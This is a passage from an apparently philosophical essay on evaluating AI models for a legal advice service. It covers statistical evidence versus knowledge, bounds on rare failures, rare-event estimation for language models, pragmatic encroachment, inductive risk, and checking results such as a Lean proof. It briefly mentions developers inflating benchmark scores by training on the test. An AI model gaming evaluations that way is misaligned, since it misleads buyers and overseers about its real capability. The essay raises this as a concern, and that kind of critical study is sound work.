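Some philosophers think people making decisions should not care whether they have knowledge. In *The disvalue of knowledge*, Papineau (2019) calls the concept of knowledge a relic of a bygone age and argues that concern with it distorts how courts use statistics, and much else.

Enoch and colleagues also argue that courts should care more about avoiding mistakes than about having knowledge, even though they have explained why the witness is better evidence. They ask readers to choose between two legal systems for their children to live under. The first gives more weight to whether courts know that the accused is guilty, but the second convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would mean accepting more wrongful convictions for the sake of a philosophical nicety. They still think that courts should be wary of statistical evidence,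 because of its effect on incentives. If a court would find against Blue Bus regardless of whose bus it was, the company has less reason to drive carefully. Benchmarks can have the same effect, since a developer has less reason to build a capability if buyers will accept a score that training on the test could produce.

In *Truth, Knowledge, and the Standard of Proof in Criminal Law*, Littlejohn argues that it is wrong to convict people on statistical evidence, while accepting that there is a powerful argument for doing so. That argument treats a verdict as a decision under risk and recommends whichever verdict has the best expected value. The advice service doesn't punish anyone, though, and a reason against punishing people on statistical evidence need not count against advising them on it.

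The probabilistic view seems right for the service, which will handle thousands of clauses. If one model makes fewer harmful mistakes than another, the service should prefer it, even if the other gives its users more knowledge. But the evaluator still has to consider shortcuts and differences between the test and deployment, because the probability has to be the right one for the client's clause, and in the earlier example it was only 69% for rare kinds.

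### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures are unacceptable even at a low rate. Suppose the service fears that the model will cite a statute that doesn't exist, and that it never did so on the 1,000 test clauses. If it does so with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no such failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

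(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. At that rate, a service that handles 500,000 clauses a year could still give its clients 1,500 invented statutes. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and a single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion as too small to estimate by plain sampling, and notes that large-scale use can make such events practically certain.

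The calculation holds only if the trials are independent draws from the conditions of use. For example, testing a model on three million clauses from websites' terms gives no bound on its failure rate for leases. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing the next n tasks without failure under a given pattern of use. On this definition, the same model can be more reliable for some users than for others.

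Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical systems in airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

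Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches a system run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the future period t is as long as the observed failure-free period t₀, this probability is only one half, even after a perfect record. To have even odds of a billion hours without a failure, an observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

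Other evidence, such as a development method's track record, helps less than one might hope. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the observer again had no opinion beforehand, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. The same estimate would apply to an AI developer with ten good releases, but its next model may differ from the earlier ones in ways that make failure more likely.

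In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject and found their basic message still valid. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this made it more important that the test set-up and scoring be trustworthy. Scoring is a serious difficulty for language models, because no service can pay lawyers to grade three million answers, and if an automatic grader misses one failure in ten, the 3/n bound needs to be corrected.

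### Shortcuts to a lower bound

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures with fewer trials. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million runs. They tested three small models on school arithmetic problems whose names and numbers could be changed, and found that failures clustered around particular values. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures occurred when two-sevenths of the golf balls were blue.

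One method samples more often from the inputs that cause failures, and gives those inputs less weight in the final estimate to compensate. For one model and problem, it needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. It also distinguished models that an ordinary test would have treated as equal. On one problem, two models that were both right more than 99.9% of the time had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

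Kim and colleagues could weight the results correctly because they had written the problems and so knew how often each input would occur. Nobody has that information for tenants' leases. Clustered failures also make a low failure rate especially sensitive to changes in the mix of inputs. If the contract model fails only on one letting agent's leases, and that agent's share of leases grows from 0.1% to 10%, the failure rate can grow a hundredfold.

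*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses another method to address the mismatch between tests, which typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, and deployed models, which answer billions a day. For each test query, the researchers estimate the probability of a harmful answer, which may be above zero even if every answer so far has been safe. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The highest probability tends to grow in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so the researchers fit a line to the ten most dangerous test queries and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

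When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of trouble, but not to show that a failure is rare enough to meet a strict requirement. They also assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so an evaluator who uses their method still has to defend premise 4.

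### One score and two uses

Suppose the service uses the contract model to draft advice that a lawyer later revises, and also to prepare legal claims that go to court without anyone reading them first. The model's benchmark score is the same for both uses, but a mistake could do more harm in a claim that no one has checked.

Suppose also that a lawyer can check an answer for £5 and that the check catches every mistake. Skipping the check saves money on average if the probability of a mistake, multiplied by its cost, is less than £5. If the error rate is 4% and a mistake in a draft costs £50 to fix, the expected cost is £2, so the check isn't worth paying for. If a mistake in a court filing costs the client £5,000, the expected cost at the same error rate is £200. The error rate for filings would have to be below 0.1% to justify skipping the check, and by the rule above, establishing that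 would take about 3,000 filings without a mistake.

Philosophers disagree about whether the difference in stakes also changes what the evaluator *knows*. In a case Jason Stanley discusses, Hannah plans to pay in a cheque on Friday but finds a long queue at the bank. She remembers the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. If it doesn't matter when she pays in the cheque, she seems to know that the bank will be open the next day. If she has an important bill to pay and almost no money in her account, she seems not to know this, even though her evidence is the same.

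Stanley, John Hawthorne, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath have defended versions of *pragmatic encroachment*, the view that knowledge depends partly on the stakes. One argument for it starts from the principle that someone who knows something can rationally act as if it is true. Hannah can't rationally go home without paying in the cheque when so much depends on it, so in that case she doesn't know that the bank will be open. Unlike contextualism, this view makes knowledge depend on what is at stake for Hannah, not on the standards of whoever is talking about her.

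*Are folks purists or pragmatic encroachers?* describes *purism*, the view that stakes affect what a person should do but not what she knows, as the long-standing orthodoxy. Purists can point out that if stakes affected knowledge, Hannah would lose hers just because a bill arrived, though the bill is no evidence about the bank's opening hours. They can also reject the principle about action or interpret it more weakly. McGrath's *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* examines the reply that what Hannah knows gives her a reason to go home, but the high stakes can defeat this reason.

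Thomson suggests that stakes limit what people may *say*. Telling someone "I know" invites them to rely on one's word. Someone who put cold chicken in the fridge this morning may say they know it is there if the listener only wants a snack. If the listener would suffer a terrible loss by being wrong, the speaker should go and look first, even though they may already know it is there. Similarly, an evaluator who tells the service "I know the model can do this" needs to be surer if the service will let the model file claims alone.

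On the encroachment view, the evaluator may know that the model can do the job when the job is drafting, but not when it is filing. A purist would say the evaluator knows the same things in both cases. Purists and defenders of encroachment would both tell the service to check the filings, so the service doesn't have to settle the dispute.

An evaluator can avoid much of this dependence on stakes by making a more specific claim. Court filings leave less room for error than drafts, so "The model can do the job" is a stronger claim about filings, but "The model is right about at least nine in ten of clients' clauses" means the same for both. The evaluator can know this and still conclude that nine in ten isn't good enough for court. Stakes would then mainly affect how sure the evaluator must be of the rate.

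### Values in the choice of evidence

In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid judging how bad a mistake would be. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on the consequences of being wrong. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*. It is about accepting a hypothesis, which is a decision, so purists, who think the stakes don't affect whether someone knows something, can agree with it.

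Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses and can instead report probabilities and let others decide how to act. Rudner had already answered that anyone who reports a probability has accepted a claim about what the probability is. For example, an evaluator who reports a 95% upper bound has accepted a method that sets the bound too low up to one time in twenty. If clients could lose their homes, the service may prefer a 99.9% bound. With no failures in n trials, that bound is about 6.9/n, or 0.69% for 1,000 trials.

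Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. In one of her examples, pathologists studying whether dioxin causes cancer in rats disagreed about which tumours on the same slides were malignant. If they count borderline tumours as malignant, they are less likely to miss a danger but more likely to raise a false alarm. The lawyers who label contract clauses face the same choice with borderline cases, and the score the evaluator later reports depends on their decisions.

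An evaluator should therefore report how the lawyers labelled borderline clauses, and let the service decide separately whether to deploy the model. Demanding more evidence isn't always the cautious choice, because if the service rejects a useful model, some tenants will sign bad leases without advice.

### Checking the result instead of the system

For some tasks, people don't need to know beforehand what a model can do, because they can check the result. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

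The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. The communities had established four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics for Lean, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
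3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because someone could "prove" any statement in Lean by adding it as an axiom.

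Mathematicians can therefore know that the hypothesis is true without knowing how good Claude is at mathematics, how it scored on a benchmark, or whether its training data resembled the problem. A model that produced 99 invalid proofs for every valid one could have been just as useful, because the checkers would have rejected the 99. But the certificate doesn't guarantee that anything else Claude produces is correct.

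Littlewood and Strigini identified two weaknesses of proofs about software. The proof may contain a mistake, and it applies to a formal description, not to the product in the real world. Independent checkers make a mistake in the Riemann proof very unlikely. The second weakness hardly arises there, because the hypothesis is about numbers, and experts can read the formal statement to see whether it expresses the hypothesis correctly. A proof about an aircraft's software may contain no mistakes but still assume that a sensor works when it is covered in ice.

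Most tasks allow only a partial check.

| Task | What a check can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in Lean | The proof is valid | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Finding the factors of a large number | The factors multiply to give the number | Nothing, if any factors will do |
| Repairing software | The repair passes the tests | Faults that the tests don't cover |
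| Citing a court case | The case exists and contains the quoted words | Whether it supports the argument |
| Flagging unfair clauses | The flagged clauses are unfair | Whether the model missed any others |

The last row describes the advice service's problem. In the earlier example with 100 unfair clauses among 1,000, the contract model flagged 96 clauses, of which 78 were unfair. A lawyer who reads those 96 can remove all 18 false alarms. But to find the 22 unfair clauses the model missed, the lawyer would have to read the other 904 as well, and the model was supposed to save that work.

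The service could ask a second model to read the 904. If each model misses 22% of unfair clauses and their mistakes are independent, only about 5% will get past both. Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming independence. In experiments with separately written programs for the same task, using several versions improved reliability, but much less than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. If both models miss the same clauses, the service will still miss 22%.

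### Release in stages

When checking every result would be too expensive at full scale, a service can begin with a few clients, have lawyers read everything, and expand only if the results are good. The trials then come from actual use, as the 3/n rule requires. After 300 independent leases without a serious mistake, the upper bound on the rate of serious mistakes is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. Since a clean record gives only even odds that the next run of the same length will also be clean, the service shouldn't go from 300 leases to 30,000 in one step without further checks.

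An early record can also go out of date. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial release doesn't account for changes over time, and later clients may differ from the first ones. Littlewood and Strigini observe that repairing a program may introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to become confident it hasn't is to run the program for a long time afterwards. So if the developer replaces the contract model with a new version, the 3,000 clean leases are weaker evidence about the new one.

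After full release, the service can monitor complaints and corrections, and withdraw the model if they increase. This works well when failures show up quickly and people can undo the damage, as when a lawyer finds a mistake in a draft. It works badly when the model misses an unfair clause, because the tenant may not learn that the clause is unfair until the landlord enforces it two years later. By then, thousands of others may have signed similar leases. To find such failures sooner, lawyers would have to keep reading a random sample of the clauses that the model did not flag.
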